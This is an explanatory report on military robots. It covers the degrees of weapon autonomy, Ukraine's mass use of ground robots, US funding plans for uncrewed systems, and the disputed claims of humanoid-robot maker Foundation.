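# Military robots: how far governments rely on them, and whether their spread should be limited

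## Military robots and what it means to limit their spread

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that does physical military work on land, at sea or in the air. A person may steer it from a distance, or it may do part or all of a task by itself. Examples include small drones that drop grenades, carts that haul water to trenches and uncrewed boats full of explosives. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, moves over land on wheels, tracks or legs. A humanoid robot, or android, has two arms and two legs and is roughly the size of a person.

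Armies are buying military robots quickly. Ukraine has contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has built twin-Kalashnikov turret for cheap ground robots*. Governments disagree about who else should have such robots, and part of the disagreement is over what "limit military robots" means. It can mean limiting a type of machine, a type of software or the number of robots, and a rule that limits one of these can leave the others unrestricted.

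### The body and the degree of autonomy

A robot's body largely determines where it can go, what it can carry and what it costs. Its autonomy is a separate matter of how much it does without a person, and above all who picks the targets. The phrase "killer robot" blurs the two because it makes people picture a metal soldier. A weapon is autonomous because of what it does, not how it looks, as the Turkish news channel Anews put it in a report on the treaty talks in Geneva. A humanoid that a soldier steers through a headset is not an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably was one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

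Governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted. The United States has definitions for its own forces, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and much of the public debate borrows from them. In plain terms the degrees are these:

- A remotely operated robot has an operator somewhere else who sees through its sensors and decides each use of force.
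- A partly automated robot does some of the work itself, such as driving, spotting, tracking or aiming, but a person still chooses what to attack. The Pentagon's term for an armed one is a semi-autonomous weapon system, and the term also covers a missile that homes in on a target an operator picked.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

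The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without an operator's approval, even if an operator can watch and abort the attack. It calls weapons with this kind of oversight "operator-supervised". The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon does not have to pick each target individually, but may choose a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but every tank of a certain model does not. This distinction can be hard to apply. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a human chose those tanks.

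These definitions come from the 2023 text. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the text within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### One machine gun at three degrees

The Droid TW, a Ukrainian ground robot, shows that a robot's body reveals little about what it can do. DevDroid built the first models around a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun. According to *Droid TW*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the robot fits in the bed of a pickup truck, carries 480 to 1,000 rounds depending on the version and can hit people or vehicles up to a kilometre away.

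In its simplest use, the Droid is remotely operated. A soldier drives it with a tablet or gamepad, looks at the camera picture, aims and fires.

The same machine can also be partly automated. DevDroid has trained software on combat footage to recognise people and vehicles, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes one mode that alerts the operator when anything in view moves and another that looks for people. Yurii Poritskyi, the head of DevDroid, said in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* that a combat robot may sit in one place for two or three days while its turret sweeps a sector, and that nobody has to watch the screen all the time. When an alert comes, the operator identifies the target and decides whether to shoot.

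The remaining step is to let the software fire, which DevDroid does not offer. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a company representative said the guns have no automatic shooting option because the software might not distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one. He said "We can enable it" once the company has more experience and more feedback from the troops. The gun and the chassis would stay the same. Some robots may need a new component as well as a new program, since the ministry lists "additional equipment" for autonomous target acquisition, but an observer across a field would probably see no difference.

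Ukraine has already changed another weapon in a similar way. Army Technology reported that engineers added an AI module to what appears to be an existing remotely operated machine-gun station, the Khyzhak. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* describes a turret that detects and tracks incoming drones by itself, and more than ten units were using it by May 2026. Because it targets drones, a mistake is less likely to kill a friendly soldier.

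US rules treat such a change as creating a new weapon. Under the Pentagon directive, three senior officials must normally approve turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, first before formal development and again before fielding. The same rule applies to substantial changes to the algorithms of an autonomous weapon they have already approved. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a crewed base or ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also means that the owner of an approved weapon can change its behaviour quickly.

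Many weapons are kept at a lower degree of autonomy partly by choice. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. In a report on MyJoyOnline, a Ukrainian officer likewise describes many of the limits on his army's armed robots as self-imposed, for reasons of ethics and the laws of war. Such choices can change, and Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", although officials often cite such a requirement. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. When asked about this, a Pentagon official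 said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

It is uncertain whether anyone has used a robot that chooses and attacks human targets without human input, and the possible cases all involve aerial drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported test from around mid-2024, which nobody has confirmed, in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without human input. A Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack a target alone, but specialists describe it inconsistently. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, says both that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U is "fully autonomous".

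### What makes a robot highly capable

A robot needs more than autonomy to be useful. A tethered cart that reaches its destination is more useful than a machine that picks its own targets but gets stuck in a ditch.

Ground robots have most impressed soldiers with their endurance. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said that one Droid, with its operator about 10 km away, held an intersection under constant attack for 45 days in the summer of 2025, as reported in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). This is the army's own claim, and the robot presumably had breaks for batteries and ammunition, since Poritskyi speaks of two or three days at a time in position. Ground robots' other strength is payload, since one can bring 150 to 200 kg to the front in a single trip, while a heavy bomber drone carries 5 to 10 kg.

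Mobility is much weaker. The Droid moves at about 7 km/h and has a range of up to 25 km, according to razomua.media's *Ukrainian ground robot destroys Russian MT-LB in combat*. Most ground robots use wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to repair, but *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade where these robots cannot follow. Legs might close the gap, but videos of legged robots on a test course are poor evidence of how they would perform on broken ground under fire.

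Remotely operated robots also depend on their link to the operator. An enemy can jam a radio signal, and hills or weather can block it. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or a sharp edge can cut it. The Droid can use the Starlink satellite network, mobile-phone networks or a mesh in which radios pass the signal along. Autonomous navigation makes a robot less dependent on the link. For aerial drones, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that it makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The gain may not be as large on land, where the software also has to deal with mud, rubble and craters.

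The number of robots per operator matters more politically than any of these. At present it is often below one. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the explosive and a commander. Ground robots also save more lives than labour, since most still need an operator. Anduril advertises teams of drones run by one person. If that works in combat, the size of a robot force will no longer depend on how many people are willing and able to steer it.

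The last capability is finding targets. Poritskyi says the Droid can detect people at up to 1,000 m by day and at 600 to 700 m through its thermal camera, while the defence ministry lists 1.5 km for targets by day and 1 km by night. These figures come from a seller and a buyer. Detecting a person is also much easier than knowing whose side the person is on.

### From bomb disposal to machine guns

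American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used remote-controlled ground robots mainly to keep people away from bombs. By December 2018, when the Taipei Times reported on the US Army's plans to replace them, soldiers had relied on such robots for more than 15 years.

The Army wanted lighter and smarter robots. Its largest planned robot contract, worth $429 million, was for 3,000 robots of about 11 kg each that a soldier could carry in a backpack and use to defuse bombs and scout enemy positions. None of them were to carry a gun. The Army's immediate plans covered 5,000 ground robots of various sizes in total, and it was also testing uncrewed supply vehicles as big as tanks. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that year that robots would play a significant role in combat within ten to fifteen years.

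Who should have the technology was already in question. Two firms, Endeavor Robotics of Massachusetts and Roboteam of Israel, competed for the Army's robot contracts, and their dispute reached Congress and a federal court. Part of the dispute was whether the Pentagon should buy only from American companies, for fear of foreign tampering. At a defence fair in Egypt, American firms saw what they took to be Chinese copies of their robots.

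Armed ground robots came into regular use in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. Russian drones made it too dangerous to drive supplies to the front, so Ukrainian units sent small robots instead. When Russian soldiers began to ambush these robots, the units asked for robots with turrets to protect the ones carrying supplies. DevDroid ran its first field tests of the Droid in 2023, and the ministry approved it for supply in December 2024. By March 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported, according to RTÉ, that several machine-gun robots had fought Russian troops near Kharkiv alongside aerial drones. Milley's forecast now looks cautious, at least for this war.

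The cost of ground robots has changed as much as their armament. If the whole $429 million had gone on machines, each backpack robot would have cost about $143,000. Poritskyi says Ukrainian ground robots cost between $5,000 and $20,000 each. The comparison is rough, because a US contract may include spares and support, but a gap that wide changes who can afford a fleet. Unarmed robots have also become easier to arm, now that a Ukrainian company makes a Kalashnikov turret that fits on low-cost ground robots.

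### Three quantities

"Limiting the spread" of military robots can mean limiting any of three quantities. The first is the number of holders, which are the states, companies and armed groups that have such robots and can use them. The second is the total stock of robots across all holders. The third is the largest holder's share of the world's usable robot force.

The number of holders, the total stock of robots and the largest holder's share need not rise or fall together. If the largest holder gives some of its robots to allies that had none, the number of holders rises, the stock stays the same and the largest share falls. If it refuses to sell and builds faster than everyone else, the number of holders may stay low while the stock and its own share both grow. A treaty that capped every fleet could shrink the stock without reducing the number of holders.

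These three numbers are also hard to measure. Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, but a robot typically survives only seven or eight trips. The stock at any time is therefore probably far below the year's deliveries, and the capacity to make replacements may matter more than the stock. A holder's share is even harder to measure, because a thousand cargo robots are not equivalent to a thousand robots with machine guns, and because software that lets one operator run ten robots would increase a holder's usable force without adding a machine. All three numbers also count a state as one holder, so they do not show whether its robots are under one commander or many.

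The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a state could accept a complete ban on these weapons and still own any number of remotely operated robots. The talks ended in November 2026 with two more years of expert work planned and no decision on binding rules.

Most of what anyone knows about the spread of military robots comes from armed aerial drones, which more holders have had for longer, and it may not carry over to machines that walk or roll. Four positions compete over what to do:

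- Governments should build robots in quantity and supply them to their allies.
- Governments that have the technology should keep it from rival states and armed groups.
- Every state, including the strongest, should accept the same limits by treaty.
- Each state should limit who can command its robots, so that no single leader, agency or company controls too many of them.

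## How far armed forces depend on robots

An army depends on robots, however many it owns, if withdrawing them would stop a task or force soldiers to do it with many more deaths. Ukraine's army is the heaviest known user of ground robots and probably the most dependent on them. The United States plans to spend far more on uncrewed machines, but most of that money has only been requested.

### Missions, units and machines in Ukraine

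Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of ground-robot missions. The count rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). In the full series, given in 24tv.ua's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), the count rises every month and totals about 171,000 missions.

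The number of units with robots grew as well. It went from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine’s Robot Surge Is Real*, gives two more counts, for November 2025 and March 2026. Dividing missions by units shows how hard the average unit worked its robots:

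| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

Missions nearly doubled between January and May because nearly twice as many units had robots. The average unit ran slightly fewer missions in May than in January. Growth since May probably comes from each unit using its robots more. At 61 missions per unit, October's total would have required about 510 units, and Kyiv Independent reports that almost every brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion, so few brigades are left to add.

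All of these figures come from the ministry, which has a stake in them. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn "e-points" that they can spend on drones, robots and jamming equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. This gives the ministry a record it can check, but it also encourages units to log every trip, so some of the growth may only reflect more complete records.

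Earlier counts also conflict. On 7 April the ministry reported about 32,500 missions since the start of the year, according to Litnarovych. The later monthly series adds up to only 24,543 by the end of March, and a single week in April can't account for the other 8,000 or so. President Volodymyr Zelensky's mid-April figure of more than 22,000 missions in three months fits the later series better.

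Another widely repeated total, more than 66,000 missions since January, almost certainly leaves out July, when units ran nearly 20,000 more. The total appears in ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026) and, at the end of July, in Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), but the monthly figures for January to June alone add up to 66,293.

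Purchases have grown quickly but may be slightly behind plan. In April Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, Asia Times (2026) reports. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in June that the ministry was contracting 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. At the end of July the ministry put the number at "more than 22,000", so it may have fallen up to 3,000 short, unless this figure, like the mission count, was a month old. The ministry's figures are for robots contracted, and Fedorov said that deliveries were arriving gradually.

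Brigades also buy robots themselves. By June they had received 1,028 through a second online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, for UAH 487 million, or about UAH 474,000 (roughly $11,000) each, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026). Ihor Shmyryov heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, the state body that supports defence start-ups and runs the Brave1 market. He told Asia Times that he expects the year's total to pass 50,000, including these purchases.

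Even meeting Zelensky's target of 50,000 robots may not make the fleet much bigger. If a robot lasts seven or eight trips, the missions from January to October used up between 21,000 and 24,000 robots, about as many as the ministry had contracted by the summer. At October's pace, losses would reach about 50,000 a year, equal to the whole target. This estimate is rough because the count leaves out failed missions, in which many robots must be lost, and a mission may involve more than one trip. But it suggests that many of the robots Ukraine buys replace lost ones. Yuliia Trybushna of the robot maker NUMO Robotics estimates that replacing most front-line positions with robots would take 150,000 to 200,000 a year.

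### What the robots do, and who steers them

Most missions are supply runs. The 3rd Army Corps, one of the most active users, says that in a year its robots ran more than 18,000 missions, moved about 4,500 tons of cargo and brought out more than 600 wounded soldiers. That is an average of about 250 kg per mission, consistent with the 200 to 300 kg loads the ministry reports. If each successful evacuation mission carried one soldier, these missions made up about 3 percent of the total.

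Robots also lay and clear mines, scout, launch aerial drones and carry explosives into enemy positions. Some have gun turrets and fire on the small groups of Russian soldiers who slip between Ukrainian positions. One soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Asia Times that his unit uses robots to lay barbed wire in front of its defences. He said that Russian drone pilots all try to hit a robot as soon as it appears.

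Armed robots are still uncommon, however. Pavel Shurmei, of the Kastus Kalinoŭski Regiment, said his unit had tried robots with machine guns but now uses robots mainly for supply. Trybushna's explanation is that the army has not yet worked out standard ways to fight with armed robots, but her company sells robots, so she has an interest in this explanation. A simpler explanation is that cargo robots have an easier job. They have to reach a known place and come back, while combat robots have to find and hit people who are hiding.

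Soldiers steer most of these machines from a distance, and in 2025 Ukraine certified its first schools for ground-robot operators. Software is starting to take over some of the driving. In one mission, a robot from the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard travelled nearly 20 km along a planned route without an operator's intervention, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The regiment calls the mission a world first. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it, and cameras on the robot then looked for obstacles. Scanning a route beforehand won't always be possible near the enemy.

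The software steers, so the operator can watch for mines and drone ambushes. The regiment doesn't describe any robot choosing whom to shoot. Some robots do use AI in air defence. In June the 3rd Army Corps presented one that can detect, track and engage aerial targets by itself. A Brave1 representative told Asia Times that AI-enabled ground robots were already at the front, in roles that included shooting at Russia's Shahed attack drones, but did not say how many there were or how much the software decided.

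### Two celebrated cases

Two stories have done much to persuade people that robots can replace infantry. In one, the Droid defended an intersection for 45 days. In the other, robots and drones alone captured a Russian position.

The claim of a 45-day defence comes from the 3rd Army Corps itself. Even if it is accurate, the robot that replaced the soldiers at the intersection still needed a crew. People have to reload armed robots by hand, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, points out.

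The second story comes from Zelensky, who posted on 13 April 2026 that uncrewed machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said the Russian soldiers had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. In the passage that Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026) quotes, he lists seven robot models but gives neither the place nor the date of the capture.

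Asia Times describes what may be the same operation. It reports that in February 2026 the Lava regiment cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk with ground robots, explosive-carrying robots and strike drones, without sending in infantry. If this was a separate operation, it came two months before Zelensky announced a "first", so either he was announcing an older success or the two accounts define a capture differently. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side. A later assault near Lyman, in which Ukrainian forces used 28 ground robots, has slightly more outside support, because 24tv.ua reports that it stunned Russian military bloggers. That evidence is second-hand, but the bloggers had no obvious reason to flatter Ukraine.

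Something like these events very probably happened, but their implications are less certain. Barros says infantry will always have to occupy and control ground, and neither account of the captured position describes who held it the following week. In December 2025, the commander of a robot company in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that his unit had attacked with several armed robots at once and that the next step was to make such assaults routine, so they were evidently not routine then.

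### Russia and China

Russia also uses ground robots in the war. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian robotics at the Center for a New American Security, told Asia Times that Russian forces have the Courier, Depesha and Impuls models for supply, evacuation and combat, as well as machines that front-line units improvise. He thinks Russia probably has fewer ground robots at the front than Ukraine, partly because of poor communications.

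The best figures on Russia's ground robots come from Ukraine. Its Ministry of Defence claims that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between 1 January and 23 November 2026, with a peak of 511 in August, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Units film each hit, and specialists at Brave1 check the footage. Some double counting is likely, because two crews can hit the same wreck and both earn points. Even if the true figure is half as high, Russia has thousands of ground robots in service and loses hundreds in a typical month. The rough estimate of Ukraine's own losses is about five times the figure for Russia's, which fits Bendett's view that Ukraine uses more ground robots.

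China has mostly displayed its ground robots. At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed four-legged "robot wolves" and several kinds of uncrewed ground vehicle. In May 2024, Chinese troops brought a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia. These events are good evidence that the machines exist and that some soldiers have tried them, but not of how many units have robots or how well the robots would perform under fire. China has fought no recent war that would have tested them. Its factories could presumably build such machines in large numbers, but that does not show that its army depends on them.

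### American requests and American machines

US programmes for uncrewed systems have changed names several times, and their funding varies widely. The Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose), particularly for the Pacific. It requested $500 million for Replicator for fiscal 2025. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), then absorbed the initiative.

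For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG. That is roughly four times the $13.4 billion it had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The request is also about 240 times DAWG's $225.9 million from the year before, but that comparison is less fair. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers all spending on uncrewed systems, including upkeep and training, under one heading for the first time, and that DAWG would have up to five years to spend it.

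Only $1 billion of the request, less than 2 percent, was in the base budget, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reported. The other $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Much of it would not buy robots either. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the money divides as follows:

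- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", or supply under attack
- $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

ExecutiveGov calls this whole sum the Drone Dominance Program. A much smaller effort from December 2025 has the same name, with $1 billion to buy about 340,000 small aerial drones over two years, or about $2,900 per drone. The Army said it expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. These expectations are for aerial drones, so they are weak evidence about ground robots.

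Congress had approved none of the $54.6 billion by early December 2026. The reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and the two chambers had not agreed on a total for defence. Senate appropriators proposed adding $3 billion for DAWG to the regular budget in their own bill, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. If that came on top of the $1 billion in the base request, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested.

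The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for drones with one-off money, though not to the drones themselves. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it argued that companies invest in factories when they can count on steady orders, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The objection is strong, because a drone factory that opens for a single large order may have no work afterwards. The Pentagon's answer was to spread the spending over several years to keep production lines active.

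On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to run all this, with some of the powers of a separate military service. He also announced plans for Project Agincourt, the team that is to set up the command (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

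A new command of this kind needs a law. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision for one, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defence policy bill in June. The House passed its own version in July, while the Senate's stalled on the floor. Negotiators were still working on a final text at the end of November, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the new command was unlikely to be supported in it. If no law is passed, the memo says, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Money is another problem, because the start-up funds were also to come from the reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s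 new autonomous command*.

In the meantime, the Pentagon is moving DAWG into a task force under Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. By December, the Autonomous Warfare Command had a staff, a schedule and an approved mission, but no commander, no law authorizing it and no secure budget. The number of machines US troops have received from Replicator and DAWG is harder to determine. DefenseScoop reports that officials have said little about DAWG's progress since it started in 2025.

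### How contractors supply the machines

The type of contract affects how many robots an army gets, and how much it needs the company afterwards.

A research contract pays a company to develop or try out a design. The Pentagon requested the DAWG money as research funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the budget, said this was because drones now change within weeks and the military wants to keep buying improved versions instead of settling on one model. He added that the military can buy equipment with research money but doesn't typically use it to buy a large lot of one thing. Research contracts can therefore help the military find a useful robot, but they are a poor way to buy 50,000 of them.

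A production order buys an existing design in quantity. In Ukraine, the ministry first certifies a model for military use, then signs contracts with manufacturers. It certified around 50 ground robot models in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in all of 2025, and has already begun signing contracts for 2027. Units can also order from the online marketplaces, so a company whose robots keep getting stuck may lose customers within months. The drawback is that soldiers who use dozens of models need many kinds of spare parts and training.

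American officials would like longer production orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee supports multiyear contracts but cautions against them for equipment that lacks a mature design or proven production, which describes many military robots. An army that commits to one model for five years gets a lower price and keeps a factory running, but by the third year it may be buying a robot that the enemy has learned to jam.

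An army can get software with the robot or subscribe to it, paying a regular fee for the program and its updates. An update can let older robots navigate without a signal or recognise a new vehicle. But a subscription also makes the army depend on the company for as long as it uses the robot, and the company may want a say in how the army uses the robot.

If only the manufacturer has the manuals, parts and software keys for a robot, armed forces have to send it back for repair or wait for the manufacturer's technicians. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers' versions of the 2027 defence policy bill contain "right to repair" provisions, which would let US forces fix more of their own equipment. Both versions also deal with "government purpose rights", which allow the government to use a company's technical data for its own purposes and share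 it with other contractors working for it. Such rights matter most for expensive machines that stay in service for years, and less for a Ukrainian cargo robot that will probably be destroyed within weeks and need replacing.

### What would stop without the robots

Without robots, supply to the most exposed Ukrainian positions would suffer first, because the Kyiv Independent reports that ordinary vehicles can no longer make supply runs there. At 250 kg per mission, robots could have moved up to 7,800 tonnes in October. A heavy bomber drone would need 25 to 50 flights to replace one robot's load. Soldiers could carry the rest on their backs, as they did before, but more of them would die. Supply would not stop along the whole front, because robots don't yet do all of it, though Fedorov's stated goal is for them to handle 100 percent of front-line logistics.

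Evacuation of the wounded would mostly continue without robots. Soldiers cited by UA.News say robots account for at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations. The figure probably understates how much robots matter to the wounded, since a unit tends to send a robot where people cannot go. A unit may lose several robots before one gets a wounded soldier out, but Trybushna says, "It’s better to lose four machines than one soldier."

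Combat would change least. Infantry would have to return to the few positions that robots now guard, and soldiers would again go first in assaults. This could change if robots replace up to a third of the soldiers along Ukraine's front, which Andrii Biletsky, the commander of the 3rd Army Corps, said in March could eventually happen. An army that had cut its front-line infantry by a third could not quickly rebuild it if the robots failed.

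Ukraine also depends more on a steady supply of new robots than on its existing stock. At October's pace, it would need around 4,000 a month to replace losses, so an interruption in the supply of motors, batteries or radios could affect the front within weeks. Russia seems to depend on robots less. Ukraine's ministry says that Russian units that lose their robots rely more on armoured vehicles and soldiers for supply, so they can still get supplies through, though at greater risk to soldiers and vehicles.

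If US forces lost their ground robots, bomb-disposal teams would have to approach more explosives themselves, but no American supply line or defensive position is known to rely on the machines. Ukraine came to depend on robots because Russian drones had made its trucks unusable. The United States could become dependent through budget choices before combat forces it to, if it gives up the alternatives to pay for robots. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the reconciliation money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to fund drones and other autonomous systems.

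## Humanoid robots in military service

Humanoid robots have so far played almost no part in war. The best-known company making them for armies had deployed about ten by September 2026, while Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots ran more than 31,000 missions in October. Armies and investors are still interested in humanoids because a robot shaped like a soldier could in principle do any physical job a soldier does.

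### Why an army would want a human shape

Doors, stairs, ladders, tools and vehicles suit a body with two arms and two legs. Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine, co-founded Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up that makes humanoids. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* he says that humanoids will get into Humvees, pick up M4 rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns, so an army could use them with the equipment it already has. According to The Indian Express' *From dance floor to war*, Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, thinks humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships if their balance, perception and endurance improve. She expects other robots to be cheaper for simpler supply and scouting missions.

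The argument for humanoid robots is weakest for weapons. The Droid TW already carries a Browning machine gun on a turret and needs no hands to fire it. After watching a video of a humanoid trying to load mortar shells, Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot company, said, "You just make an auto turret" (Focal News, *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026).

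Other machines can do parts of a soldier's job. A robot dog can climb stairs, and a tracked robot with an arm can open a door. The human shape makes most sense when one machine has to do several such tasks in a row, such as climbing a ladder, opening a hatch and using a tool on the other side. LeBlanc says aircraft maintenance has attracted the most enthusiasm so far. Two humanoids could travel with a large drone, service it and load themselves back on board. Maintenance is a more believable first job than storming a building, because an airfield is flat and the work is much the same each time.

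The humanoid shape also has drawbacks. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints even to stand still, whereas a cart on four wheels stays upright with its power off. Balance, dozens of electric motors, computing and cameras constantly drain the battery, according to 24tv.ua. These parts also add to the robot's price. Foundation's robot costs about $150,000, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*.

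### Foundation's robots and its claims

Foundation's first model, the Phantom MK-1, is about 1.75 m tall and weighs 80 kg. It walks at 1.7 metres per second and carries about 20 kg, although Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* gives 40 kg. A language model turns instructions into movements, and an operator can supervise or take over. Foundation leases the robot for $100,000 a year. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in September that the company had deployed around ten humanoids. Some went to the US Air Force and some to car factories.

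The company is best known for its doubtful claims that it has $24 million in Pentagon contracts and that it sent the first humanoid robots to a war zone.

Most reports describe Foundation's $24 million as research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Such contracts would pay for tests, not for supplying robots to the troops. Focal News, a local San Francisco outlet, reports that federal spending records show no such contract with Foundation, and only four contracts, worth $3.22 million in total, with its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. Foundation inherited several contracts when it bought Boardwalk in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, and others came through a research partner, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

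Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" because Eric Trump, the president's son, has invested in Foundation and is its chief strategy adviser. He became an adviser only in 2026, so political favour is unlikely to explain the contracts that came with Boardwalk. But those contracts are poor evidence that the Pentagon wants Foundation's robots.

Foundation says it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026 for trials in supply and reconnaissance. Thubron reports in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* that Pathak said the trials had shown the robots could pick up supplies. But Focal News reports that Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said they never crossed the border. The Ukrainian state body Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest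 we'd actually delivered a demo". Brave1 has no obvious reason to hide a successful trial, and LeBlanc has partly conceded the point, so the robots probably did no useful work in Ukraine.

Foundation is also far behind its production targets, which were 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. Its factory can make 300 to 500 a year, so the 2026 target alone would take 20 to 33 years to meet. Pathak now calls the earlier targets "pretty ambitious", and the company is building a second site.

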